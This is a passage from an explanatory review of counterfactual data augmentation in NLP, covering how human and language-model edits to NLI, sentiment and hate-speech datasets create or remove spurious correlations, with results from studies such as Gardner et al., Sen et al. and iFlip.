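When editors repeatedly make the same kinds of edits, they can leave a relevant feature unchanged, which can keep a model from learning it. They can also create a new shortcut, because the words they habitually use to produce a label begin to predict that label.

Suppose an NLI dataset has 100 entailments and 100 contradictions. "Not" occurs in 10 hypotheses of each kind, so the word doesn't predict the label. Editors then revise every example to reverse its label. They turn 30 of the entailed hypotheses into contradictions by inserting "not". They delete "not" from the 20 hypotheses that already contain it, and never insert it to produce an entailment. The revisions therefore include 30 hypotheses with "not", all of them contradictions. Although every edit was correct and minimal, 40 of the 50 hypotheses with "not" in the combined dataset are contradictions,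 so the word now predicts contradiction with 80% accuracy.

### Negation and word overlap

Joshi and He found this pattern in the NLI data that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had collected. In the seed examples, contradiction was already the most common label for hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't", and adding the revisions raised its share. Kaushik and colleagues' word lists are consistent with this. "No" is among the ten words that editors inserted most often when they turned an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction, but it isn't on the list for the opposite change.

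Joshi and He then compared training on seeds and revisions with training on an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs. One of their two tests, the negation stress test, adds "and false is not true" to the hypotheses of MNLI pairs, which doesn't change the correct label. The other consists of MNLI pairs that have a negation in the hypothesis but are not contradictions. The table gives accuracy (%) with the standard deviation over runs.

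| Training data | Negation stress test | MNLI pairs with a negation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 57.5 ± 4.6 | 63.3 ± 3.8 |
| Seeds and revisions | 49.6 ± 1.5 | 55.7 ± 4.2 |

Training with revisions lowered accuracy by 7.9 and 7.6 points. Part of this loss may be unrelated to negation, since RoBERTa also lost 3.8 points on all of MNLI when Joshi and He trained it on the revisions.

Huang and colleagues provide better evidence that revisions can make models worse at handling negation. Their models did equally well on MNLI with revised or unrevised training data, but those trained with revisions did worse on the negation stress test. They did even worse than models trained on the 1,700 seeds alone, so adding about 6,600 revised examples did harm. Huang and colleagues suspected that the revisions had strengthened a link between negation and contradiction already in the seeds, and Joshi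 and He's label counts later supported this.

Joshi and He similarly found that including the revisions made entailment more common among pairs where the premise contains more than 90% of the hypothesis's words. One edit suggests how this can happen. The premise describes a woman washing dishes on the banks of a river, and the original, neutral hypothesis says she is washing dishes in the river "while camping". The editor deleted "while camping" to make the hypothesis entailed. Deleting an unsupported detail is a natural minimal edit, but it also increases the share of the hypothesis's words that appear in the premise.

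It is less clear that the revisions made models rely more on word overlap. The usual test is HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". On pairs like this, without entailment, Joshi and He's models scored below 10% whether they were trained on revisions or on ordinary data, so the revisions could not have lowered the scores much.

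HANS is also harder than comparable examples from MNLI. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, trained BERT on MNLI, and it correctly labeled 12.9% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS but 82.5% of the non-entailed pairs with high overlap in MNLI. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so failures on HANS may reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on overlap.

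A pattern in the labels doesn't prove that a model uses it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) edited the context of examples so that a classifier given only part of the input would fail. Models given the full input still got most of these examples right. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) found that full-input models may still rely on such patterns, depending on the task and the data. The accuracy results on negation are therefore more important than the label counts.

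### Telling revisions from originals

Editing can also leave traces that mark a text as a revision, whatever its label. Kaushik and colleagues tested for this by training classifiers to distinguish originals from revisions. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy (%).

| Classifier | Film reviews | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 50.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
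| Linear (SVM) | 67.4 | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| Naive Bayes | 69.2 | 66.7 | 66.6 |
| BERT | 77.3 | 64.8 | 69.7 |

The linear classifier and naive Bayes ignore word order, so word choice alone must be enough to identify many of the revised reviews. The NLI edits were much harder to detect, and only BERT beat the baseline, by 3 points on hypotheses. A classifier can match that baseline of two thirds by calling everything a revision, because each original pair has two revisions of each kind. Accuracy is a poor measure when the classes are so unequal. A test with equal numbers of originals and revisions would show more clearly whether the NLI edits leave traces.

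A model that can tell revised reviews from originals can still use "horror" as a shortcut, by treating the word as a sign of a negative review in originals and a positive one in revisions. If 80% of the original horror reviews are negative, this rule is right 80% of the time when the model recognises every revision, and about 66% of the time when it tells revisions from originals with BERT's accuracy of 77.3%. A model that can't tell them apart would be right 50% of the time using the word alone. A neural network can learn this rule, but a linear classifier can't, because it gives "horror" the same weight in every review.

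The rule would give no advantage on new data, which contains no revisions, because the model would again treat "horror" as a sign of negative sentiment. BERT's gains on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets therefore suggest that it did not mainly learn this rule.

### Biased writing as rejection

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, developed a theory of how writers' habits produce artifacts and when edits can remove them. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature, such as a word, gives any information about the label. With two equally likely labels, *p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature *x*ᵢ. The label can then be predicted only from combinations of features.

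They model a biased writer as someone who draws examples from an unbiased source but discards some of them. Whenever word *i* occurs with one of the labels, say the negative one, the writer rejects the example with probability *r*ᵢ and draws again. Of every 200 examples containing the word, 100 are positive and all of these survive. The other 100 are negative, and only 100(1 − *r*ᵢ) survive. The share of positive examples among those that remain is

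*p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 1 / (2 − *r*ᵢ)

This value is 0.5 when *r*ᵢ is 0 and rises to 1 as *r*ᵢ approaches 1. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome resembles that of many real biases, not that people write this way.

The word "nobody" in SNLI is an extreme case. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, found that 2,368 training pairs containing it are labeled contradiction and only 13 have another label. With three labels, if examples with the other two are rejected equally often, the formula becomes 1 / (3 − 2*r*ᵢ). SNLI's writers therefore behaved as if they had rejected about 99.7% of the possible examples in which "nobody" had a different label.

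To find less obvious cases, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test of proportions. If a word occurs *n* times and has a given label in a share *p̂* of them, then

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

where *p*₀ is the share expected without bias, which is one third in SNLI. They set the significance level at 1% and divided it by the 28,000 words in the vocabulary, because testing so many words would otherwise produce many false alarms. This requires a *z* of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times counts as an artifact if about 57% of its occurrences have the same label, but for a word that occurs 10,000 times, about 36% is enough.

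Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the bias but makes it easier to detect. With two labels and a rejection rate of only 10%, the expected share is 52.6%. The expected *z* is then about 1.7 after 1,000 occurrences and 5.3 after 10,000.

Many ordinary SNLI words failed the test, including "for" and "to", which are associated with neutral, and "there" and "near", associated with entailment. To see whether a model had learned these associations, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. ALBERT gave the label a higher probability for the high-*z* words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that such unnatural inputs may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

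### When an edit removes a bias

The theory then considers an editor who takes examples from the biased dataset, changes some words and labels the results. Two quantities matter for each word *i*. Among the edited texts that contain the word, *e*ᵢ is the share in which the editor added it, and *s*ᵢ, the edit sensitivity, is the share in which the label changed. Gardner and colleagues assume that the words, the edits to them and the label changes are all independent. A rearrangement of their formula shows what happens to the bias:

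bias after editing = (1 − *e*ᵢ)(1 − 2*s*ᵢ) × bias before editing

Here, bias is the difference between *p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) and 0.5. Gardner and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that it disappears in exactly three cases: the original data was unbiased (*r*ᵢ = 0), the editor added the word to every edited text that contains it (*e*ᵢ = 1), or the label changed in half of those texts (*s*ᵢ = ½). They consider only the last case practical, so they advise editors to flip the label about half the time.

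Counterfactual revision always flips the label, so *s*ᵢ is 1. For a word that editors never change, such as "horror", *e*ᵢ is 0, so the revisions have the opposite bias to the originals and the two sets together are balanced. Suppose 80% of the original "horror" reviews are negative. If editors instead follow the advice to flip half the labels, the edited set is balanced by itself, but 65% of the "horror" reviews in the combined set are still negative. Flipping half the labels suits an edited dataset that replaces the originals, while flipping every label works better for unedited words when the originals stay in the training set.

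Gardner and colleagues checked two sets of expert edits against the theory. For BoolQ, the median edit sensitivity was 0.43. Many words in the original questions were associated with the answer "yes", while almost no word in the edited questions had a significant association. For IMDb, where editors always flipped the label, the sensitivity was 1, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals. Both results fit the theory, but the BoolQ result is less conclusive. The test compares each word's rate of "yes" answers with 50%, so a surplus of "yes" answers in the original questions would also make many words look biased.

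The proposition doesn't cover the earlier example of "not", because it assumes that the words an editor adds are unrelated to the new label. Two of the three conditions held in that example, since the original data was unbiased and editors added every "not" in the revisions. The third failed because editors added the word only to make contradictions, so 80% of the hypotheses with "not" in the combined data were contradictions. Gardner and colleagues concede that their assumptions are unrealistic for human edits and that an editor who violates them can bias an unbiased dataset. They present the result as a guide to monitoring edits during collection.

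Monitoring might also miss a new artifact at first. If 40 of a word's 50 occurrences are in contradictions, *z* is 4.2, which is below the threshold of about 5 for a large vocabulary. With ten times as much data, the same proportion would give a *z* of 13.4.

Hiring more editors averages out habits that differ between people, but not those that come from shared instructions or common ways of using words. Forbidding a particular habit may not work. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) warns that people told to revise NLI examples without using negation may find another shortcut.

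Despite these risks, Gardner and colleagues see value in editing because an ordinary sample rarely contains two texts that differ in only one feature. The sample therefore provides little information about how often a small change should alter the label. A learner biased toward simple rules may then learn one that ignores some changes that should alter the label, and edited examples exclude some of those rules.

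### Whether "amazing" is an artifact

If sentiment analysis is treated as a competency problem, "amazing" is an artifact in film reviews because most reviews that contain it are positive. Gardner and colleagues accept that this correlation is useful to a system built to classify reviews. They object to relying on it when the goal is a machine that understands how people express sentiment. A competent reader knows that "amazing" may be negated or sarcastic and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

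Edited film reviews are bound to fail this standard. When the editors hired by Kaushik and colleagues made negative reviews positive, "amazing" was among the ten words they inserted most often, so the revisions add to its association with praise.

Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* that some of these associations are more suspect than others. If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Reviewers elsewhere may dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. By this standard, the edited reviews strengthen the right kind of association, between words like "amazing" and the sentiment of the review.

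Eisenstein also shows how unnatural a dataset without single-word associations would be. In his toy grammar, a positive sentence combines either a plain verb with a positive adjective ("was great") or a negated verb with a negative adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). Negative sentences use the opposite pairings. If one sentence in ten is negated, whatever its sentiment, a positive adjective indicates a positive sentence 90% of the time. The verb and the adjective would both be uncorrelated with sentiment only if half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones were negated. Even then, changing either word would reverse the sentiment, so a word can determine the label in context without being correlated with it. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can identify the harmful correlations without knowledge of the task, which a human editor contributes.

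As he points out, his causal test does not separate "not" from "amazing", because changing either word can change the label. Joshi, Pan and He distinguish such words by their probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another word replaced it. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. The film title "Titanic" is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive review. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction but rarely sufficient, so a model should use it together with the rest of the sentence. When Joshi and colleagues removed such features from a model's internal representation, performance fell significantly. Collecting negated hypotheses with all three labels, for example by editing their premises, is therefore a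 better remedy for the negation artifact than keeping negation out of the data.

Balancing the labels of single words may not be enough. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give four training texts as an example: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, but a model can still memorise the pairs. It may then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words would require balancing longer sequences too, and a dataset balanced for every sequence would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that some associations are worth learning as defaults, such as the association between receiving a gift and being happy.

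Serrano and colleagues tested balancing on real data. Without changing the text of SNLI and two other datasets of sentence pairs, they gave some training examples more weight than others so that thousands of words became less predictive of the label. RoBERTa models trained on the reweighted data were somewhat less biased, but they still did better when a word appeared with its usual label. The reweighting also strengthened the association between some two-word phrases and labels.

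These results may not apply fully to revisions. To balance "nobody" in SNLI by weighting alone, each of the 13 examples that contain the word but are not contradictions would need to count about 360 times as much as each contradiction that contains it, and a model could memorise those 13. Revisions instead provide new examples, but an edited pair balances only the words and phrases that the editor leaves intact, and the newly written phrases can still become shortcuts.

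### Harmless posts that mention a group

Group names are a risky shortcut for hate speech detection because people also use them in harmless posts, including posts that report abuse. Sen and colleagues found that models trained on edits to gender and identity words raised the most false alarms on HateCheck. The hate speech models raised fewer when their training data also included other edits.

The effect also appears on familiar data. Sen and colleagues tested posts from the training source that contain gender or identity words. The table gives the share of harmless posts that each classifier flagged. Edits made up 20% of the training data for the classifiers that used them.

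| Task and model | Originals only | Identity-word edits | Other edits | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Sexism, BERT | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Identity-word edits produced the most false alarms in every row. The mixture produced fewer, and using only other edits produced fewer still in three of the four rows. The hate speech figures are less reliable than the sexism figures because they come from only about 40 harmless posts, compared with 385 for sexism. BERT's rate of 0.08 on hate speech represents three posts.

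Some of the additional false positives may come from a general tendency to flag more posts. On the HateCheck cases about women, training with revisions raised BERT's false positive rate from 0.32 to 0.49 and lowered the share of sexist cases it missed from 0.57 to 0.41. Lowering the threshold for calling a post sexist could have a similar effect. The classifier improved on the unfamiliar posts that mention women, because the share of sexist posts it missed fell by 0.31, more than the 0.21 rise in its false positive rate.

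The direction of the edits may also have contributed. In the main sexism experiment, every revision in the training data was harmless, while two thirds of the unedited posts were sexist. A classifier that could detect traces of editing might therefore be more likely to label any unedited post sexist. Sen and colleagues did not test this, but adding revisions from harmless to sexist would remove the imbalance.

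A later comparison with more test sets found that human edits are still useful for these tasks. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of data with and without human revisions. The revisions lowered its macro F1 on familiar data but raised it on nearly all the unfamiliar test sets for sexism and hate speech. Macro F1 can rise even when a classifier flags more harmless posts.

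## Edits written by language models

A language model can revise a review in seconds, while a person needs several minutes. The revision helps in training only if its new label is correct, so a person or another model has to check the label.

### From an original to a training example

An automatic pipeline chooses what to change, generates a revision, checks that the label has flipped, filters out poor revisions and adds the rest to the training data. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* describes these steps for reviews that discuss several features of a product. In one of its examples, "The battery is excellent, but the screen is dull," the task could be to reverse the opinion of the battery without changing the opinion of the screen.

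A program first scores each word by how close it is to "battery", how the two are connected grammatically and, optionally, how much the word influences a classifier's prediction. The generator may rewrite only the highest-scoring stretch, here presumably "excellent". A second pass repairs the grammar. A classifier then checks that the opinion of the battery is now negative and the opinion of the screen is unchanged. Other checks reject revisions that are clumsy, stray too far from the original or contradict themselves, and the program keeps the best of the rest.

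Loosening the checks yields more edits but lowers their quality. With every check in place, the pipeline kept 68.9% of its candidates, and 4.6% of those it kept were contradictory. Without the contradiction filter, it kept 74.5%, of which 13.8% were contradictory. A typical contradictory edit is "The trackpad is poor and smooth", which contains a negative word but no clear verdict. Removing the check on other features did more damage, reducing the share of edits that left the other opinions unchanged from 91.1% to 69.6%.

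Human judgment enters at every step, even if nobody reads the revisions. People label the original reviews and mark the features in them, write the generator's instructions, supply the labels used to train the checking classifier, set the filter's thresholds and decide how many edits and originals to mix. Semi-automatic methods also have people check individual edits, which is expensive. To limit that cost, Balashankar and colleagues had people label only a small share of their generated edits and used a classifier to label the rest.

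### Generators before ChatGPT

Style transfer changes one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, while keeping its content. This is close to what an editor of film reviews does, so Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues tested whether it could replace the editor. They used four systems from 2017 to 2020 to reverse the sentiment of the original reviews, then trained classifiers on both versions together. The table gives BERT's accuracy (%) on unfamiliar text.

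| Training data | Amazon | Tweets | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals and human revisions | 83.3 | 82.8 | 86.6 |
| Originals and style transfer, best system | 78.4 | 79.3 | 84.7 |
| Originals and style transfer, worst system | 61.8 | 62.7 | 77.1 |
| Equal number of originals | 80.0 | 72.6 | 84.3 |

The human revisions beat all four systems on every source, and with the three other classifiers as well. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues add that style transfer often did better than an equal number of original reviews. Their figures support this only modestly, since style transfer won 8 of the 48 comparisons, 6 of them on tweets. On Amazon reviews, collecting more original reviews would have worked better than running any of these systems.

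Polyjuice, the model that Balashankar and colleagues used, is a version of GPT-2. It makes the type of edit that a user requests but doesn't target a particular label. Depending on the task, 40% to 63% of its edits leave the label unchanged, so people have to label the results.

Later methods relied on larger models and prompts. CORE searches unlabeled text for passages that might suit the opposite label, then puts them in the prompt as material for the edit. NeuroCounterfactuals dropped the requirement that edits be minimal, so the text can be more natural and varied, but an original and its revision share fewer words that are irrelevant to the label. DISCO uses a large model to generate extra candidates, then filters them with a teacher model trained on the task.

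### People and ChatGPT as editors

In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen and colleagues compared human edits on sexism and hate speech with edits generated by Polyjuice, ChatGPT (the 2023 version), and Flan-T5 large, a smaller open model that follows instructions. The human edits came from earlier projects, including the hate speech data of Vidgen and colleagues.

One original reads "I do not like female engineering teachers". Polyjuice changed it to "I do not like female managers teachers", which is ungrammatical and still sexist. ChatGPT wrote "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers", which changes the label but rewrites much of the sentence. The table shows how much the edits differ from their originals. Edit distance counts the tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, and similarity compares the meaning of the two texts on a scale where 1 means identical.

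| Editor | Edit distance, sexism | Edit distance, hate speech | Similarity, sexism | Similarity, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Sen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of data from each source. As in their 2021 study, edits made up half of the hate speech data and a quarter of the sexism data. They tested the classifiers on HateCheck and, for each task, on several datasets not used in training. For hate speech, the human edits gave the best average result. For sexism, a random mixture of human and generated edits did best. ChatGPT's edits worked nearly as well as the human ones, especially for sexism, while those from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did poorly.

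The main reason is that many generated edits had the wrong label. Sen and colleagues wanted to know what a pipeline could do with no human labor, so they gave every generated edit the opposite label to its original without checking it. Two of them then labeled 100 edits from each generator for each task. Across all three generators, 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits should have kept their original label. The figures for ChatGPT alone were 14% and 42%, which implies failure rates of about 79% and 84% for the other two generators combined.

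The small size of the edits was only part of the problem. For sexism, people changed slightly fewer tokens than Flan-T5 did, but they changed the ones that made the text sexist. Flan-T5 turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into a claim that men are less willing, which is just as much a generalisation about the sexes.

A failed edit does more harm than a missing one. In the earlier coding of film reviews, *q* is +1 for praise and −1 for blame, and *g* is +1 for a romance and −1 for a horror film. Suppose that *q* and *g* agree in 80% of the originals, and that a share *m* of the edits change nothing relevant but still get the opposite label. If failures are equally common in every kind of review, a least-squares fit to originals and edits gives

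weight on praise = (1 − *m*) / (1 − 0.36*m*²),  weight on genre = −0.6*m* × (weight on praise)

When every edit succeeds, the classifier's weights on the verdict and the genre are 1 and 0. At ChatGPT's 42% failure rate on hate speech, they are 0.62 and −0.16. The classifier relies less on the verdict and treats horror as evidence of a positive label, because the failed edits include many panned horror films labeled positive.

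ChatGPT's edits fell further behind the human ones on hate speech than on sexism, which also fits the rates of wrong labels. With ChatGPT as the editor, about 21% of the hate speech training set would have had a wrong label, compared with 3.5% of the sexism set.

Sen and colleagues also measured how easily a model could learn each edit. Their score compares the log probability of a label under the model with and without the text as input. A negative score means that the text makes its own label less likely, and the Flan-T5 edit about risk scored −1.91. Edits from Flan-T5 and Polyjuice were harder to learn than human edits on both tasks. ChatGPT's hate speech edits were slightly easier to learn than human ones, which Sen and colleagues take as a sign that they were too clear-cut to teach the model much about unfamiliar text. This result is odd because 42% of the labels in that set were wrong,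 but perhaps the wrong labels follow a pattern that a model can learn.

The comparison favors the human edits because the earlier projects had checked them and removed invalid ones, whereas nobody checked the generated edits before training. Sen and colleagues therefore call their estimate of the generators conservative. The experiment can't show how much of the human advantage would remain if both sets of edits had gone through the same check.

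*Inclusive Counterfactual Generation* reports the opposite ranking for hate speech, with edits from a language model sometimes outperforming human ones. It argues that minimal human edits often leave offensive content in text now labeled harmless. A language model prompted to use inclusive language removes more of it. This could help a classifier, but it also loses some of the close contrast that edited pairs are meant to provide.

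ChatGPT could also label posts directly from a few examples, and it often beat the classifiers trained on edits. It did badly on a sexism dataset published after its release, so Sen and colleagues suspect that its training data included some of the older test sets. Generated edits are still useful for training a small classifier that is cheap to run.

### Checking whether the label flipped

A filter can remove failed edits, but only as well as its judge can recognise them. Suppose that a share *f* of the edits really flip the label, and that the judge accepts a share *t* of these and a share *u* of the failures. The share of accepted edits with a correct label is

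*ft* / (*ft* + (1 − *f*)*u*)

For ChatGPT's hate speech edits, *f* is 0.58. A judge that accepts 90% of the real flips and 30% of the failures would raise the share of correct labels from 58% to 81% and discard about a third of the edits.

*Truth or Twist?* tested how well language models write these edits. Five generators with 7 to 70 billion parameters edited news articles from AG News, short film reviews from SST-2 and NLI pairs from SNLI. Fifteen models judged the results, and 90 people labeled a sample of 45 edits for each generator and dataset. The table shows the percentage of edits that changed the label according to different judges, for Qwen2.5-7B with one way of prompting it.

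| Judge | AG News | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.0 | 62.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B itself | 59.6 | 85.8 | 55.8 |
| Phi4-14B, not trained on the dataset | 60.8 | 86.2 | 65.4 |
| BERT, trained on the dataset | 35.4 | 85.0 | 66.4 |

The models missed many flips in news and NLI and counted too many in film reviews. Across all the experiments, even the best judge's overall rate differed from the human rate by 22.8 points on average. Comparing overall rates could understate the disagreement, because a judge and a group of people can both rate 60% of edits as successful but choose different edits.

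Models that came from a different family than the generator and had not been trained on the dataset most often came closest to the human figures. Models trained on the dataset did worst, although they were the most accurate on ordinary examples. BERT scored 95% on AG News but recognised fewer than half as many flips as people did. *Truth or Twist?* attributes this to data contamination. Another plausible cause is that the classifiers relied on shortcuts. A classifier trained on ordinary news may have learned to label any article that names a baseball team as sports. If an edit changed the topic but kept the team's name, the classifier would still predict sports, and the edit would appear to have failed.

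The human evaluations have problems too. Annotators judged that every sampled SNLI edit had changed the label, for all five generators and both prompting methods. No generator is likely to be that reliable, and the study suggests that inserted keywords influenced the annotators. Agreement between annotators was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

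One edit shows why edited texts can be hard to label. Llama3-70B had to turn a report of a baseball game into business news. It inserted "in the stock market", changed "batters" to "deals" and "innings" to "quarters", and moved the game from the National League to the "National Exchange". In the edited text, the Arizona Diamondbacks still beat the New York Mets 2-0. A judge model labeled the article business, though its response mentioned that the article named a famous pitcher and expressed uncertainty about the contradiction. Neither sports nor business is really right, so a pipeline that forces a choice between them will add a bad example either way.

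The errors a judge misses are also unlikely to be random. A judge that treats "stock market" as proof of business news will accept every sports report containing that phrase as business news, so the mislabeled examples will all teach the same false rule.

*Truth or Twist?* also trained BERT on 500 originals and their edits, using each judge's labels in turn. On ordinary AG News articles, accuracy rose from 76.6% to between 77.4% and 88.1%, though the baseline had only half as many examples. On edited articles that people had labeled, every combination of generator and judge lowered accuracy, from 30.7% to between 23.5% and 30.1%. Counterfactual revisions should help most on edited articles, so the gains on ordinary news probably came from having more text. On edited film reviews, accuracy rose from 51.6% to as much as 60.0%.

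### Generated edits as training data in 2026

*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes iFlip, a method that retries failed edits. A language model edits a text, and a classifier predicts the label of the result. If the prediction hasn't changed to the target label, the language model gets the failed edit back with feedback and tries again. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced the prediction, or a written critique. The loop stops at the first successful edit.

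Trying repeatedly and stopping in time seem to matter more than the feedback. When OLMo2-7B generated the edits, a single plain prompt changed BERT's prediction for 30.5% of edited SNLI premises. The loop changed it for 50.8% without feedback, 63.8% with a written critique, and 67.2% when it pointed the generator to *randomly* chosen words.

Wang and colleagues then compared these edits with human ones as training data. The table gives accuracy (%) after adding each kind of edit to the same originals. The iFlip ranges cover six kinds of feedback. For SNLI, the first pair of columns is for training with edited premises and the second for edited hypotheses.

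| Edits added | IMDb | Revised IMDb | SNLI | Revised premises | SNLI | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 50.1 | 40.9 | 33.4 | 40.9 | 33.9 |
| Human | 92.7 | 91.3 | 42.3 | 50.9 | 58.4 | 57.0 |
| Single plain prompt | 79.9 | 71.7 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 40.3 | 37.6 |
| iFlip | 87.9–93.1 | 71.1–90.9 | 37.4–40.4 | 27.0–33.0 | 37.5–44.1 | 33.8–36.9 |

On film reviews, the best generated edits matched human edits. On revised premises in NLI, human edits led the best version of iFlip by 17.9 points, and every version of iFlip did worse than adding no edits. Wang and colleagues describe the advantage of human edits as marginal, which is true of film reviews but not of NLI.

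The revised test examples favor human edits, since people wrote both under the same instructions. But human edits of hypotheses also led by at least 14 points on ordinary SNLI pairs, where that advantage doesn't apply. The experiment has no control trained on an equal number of extra original examples. The classifier trained on originals alone scored only 40.9% on a task where guessing gives about 33%, so the large gains on film reviews are weak evidence of how much edits would help a well-trained model.

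On news topics, for which no human edits were available, adding edits from iFlip with a written critique raised accuracy from 66.9% to 81.8%. The training set with these edits was also about twice as large as the one without them.

The results are less encouraging outside English. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* used Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-27B and Llama3.3-70B to edit NLI pairs and topic-labeled sentences in six languages, and used the edits to train a multilingual version of BERT. When all the training data was English, the edits raised accuracy on English NLI from 68.7% to between 69.9% and 71.7%. But accuracy in the other five languages fell in 13 of 15 comparisons, by as much as 5.1 points for Arabic.

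Training on all six languages worked better for NLI, with gains in English, Arabic, German and Spanish whichever model wrote the edits. Swahili scores fell by 1.3 to 3.8 points. Results for topic classification were mixed, ranging from a gain of 4.0 points in English to a loss of 8.1 in Swahili. The scores imply a test set of only 99 sentences per language, so the English gain means about four more sentences were classified correctly.

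Some faulty edits are easy to spot. The generators sometimes returned the original unchanged (6.7% of the topic sentences) or answered in English when the text was in Swahili or Arabic. Removing these two kinds of error improved the classifiers overall. It is harder to catch an edit that inserts "not" without changing the label, or one that changes the classifier's prediction but not the correct answer.

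*Macro* tries to improve the generator itself. For each text, the generator writes several edits, and a program scores each one on whether it changes the generator's own prediction, by how wide a margin, and how little of the text it alters. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce edits like the best one and less likely to produce edits like the worst.

Gemma3-12B, fine-tuned on topic-labeled sentences in seven languages, reached an average accuracy of 92.5% without edits, 93.1% with edits from *Macro* and 91.8% with edits from an ordinary prompt. On Bible verses the figures were 76.9%, 77.2% and 75.2%. *Macro* concludes that edits help only when they are good enough. The results point that way, but the gains are tiny. The percentages imply 204 test sentences and 111 test verses per language, so *Macro*'s edits added nine correct answers out of 1,428 on the sentences and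 three out of 777 on the verses. Many of these test items are also translations of one another. The losses from ordinary prompting, ten and thirteen answers, are not much stronger evidence.

The generators in these experiments are open models with at most 70 billion parameters, much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Better generators should fail less often, but it is unknown how much this would help a classifier, particularly for NLI, where the generated edits did worst.

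### The generator's idea of what matters

A human editor who changes "dull" and leaves "horror" alone judges which word decides the label. When a language model writes the edit, that choice comes from the model. If the model relies on the same shortcuts as the classifier, its edits could pass them on rather than remove them.

The risk of mislabeled examples is greatest when a classifier decides whether an edit worked. Suppose a classifier calls a film review positive when *q* + 2*g* is above zero, where *q* is the verdict (+1 for praise, −1 for a pan) and *g* is the genre (+1 for romance, −1 for horror). This classifier relies more on genre than on the verdict. A panned horror film scores −3. Reversing the verdict raises the score only to −1, so a loop like iFlip would reject this correct edit. Changing the genre to romance raises the score to +1, so the loop would stop and add a panned romance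 to the training data as a positive review. Edits that change a prediction can explain the classifier, but training data needs edits that change the correct label. *Truth or Twist?* stresses this distinction, but many pipelines train on edits that were selected for changing a prediction.

The noise experiments of Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues support the objection. On Yelp, classifiers did no better than guessing after losing the words that editors had changed, but still beat guessing after losing the words that attention or saliency had picked. However, those automatic methods identify what influenced a small network, which is different from asking a large language model to rewrite a review.

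Edits by large models don't seem to follow the classifier very closely. Wang and colleagues found that their generators often rephrased the whole sentence, regardless of which words were listed as influential. Directing them to the most influential words instead of the least influential ones raised the success rate by only about 1%, though it reduced the amount of editing by 11%. The edits apparently depended more on the generator than on the classifier's shortcuts.

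A language model that imitates human editors will also reproduce their habits. In the sexism data, Sen and colleagues found that people and ChatGPT both tended to make posts harmless by deleting gendered words. A classifier trained on such edits can learn to associate any mention of women with sexism.

People also don't agree on a single set of relevant words, as the low overlap between two editors of the same film review showed. A model therefore shouldn't have to match one person exactly. A fair test would have a model and two people revise the same reviews, and compare the model's overlap with each person to the overlap between the two people. People would then check all the revisions in the same way, and separate classifiers would be trained on equal numbers of correct human and model revisions. If the human edits still produced the better classifier, wrong labels could not be the reason,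 and the choice of words would be the most likely explanation.

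## Edited pairs in the training of reward models

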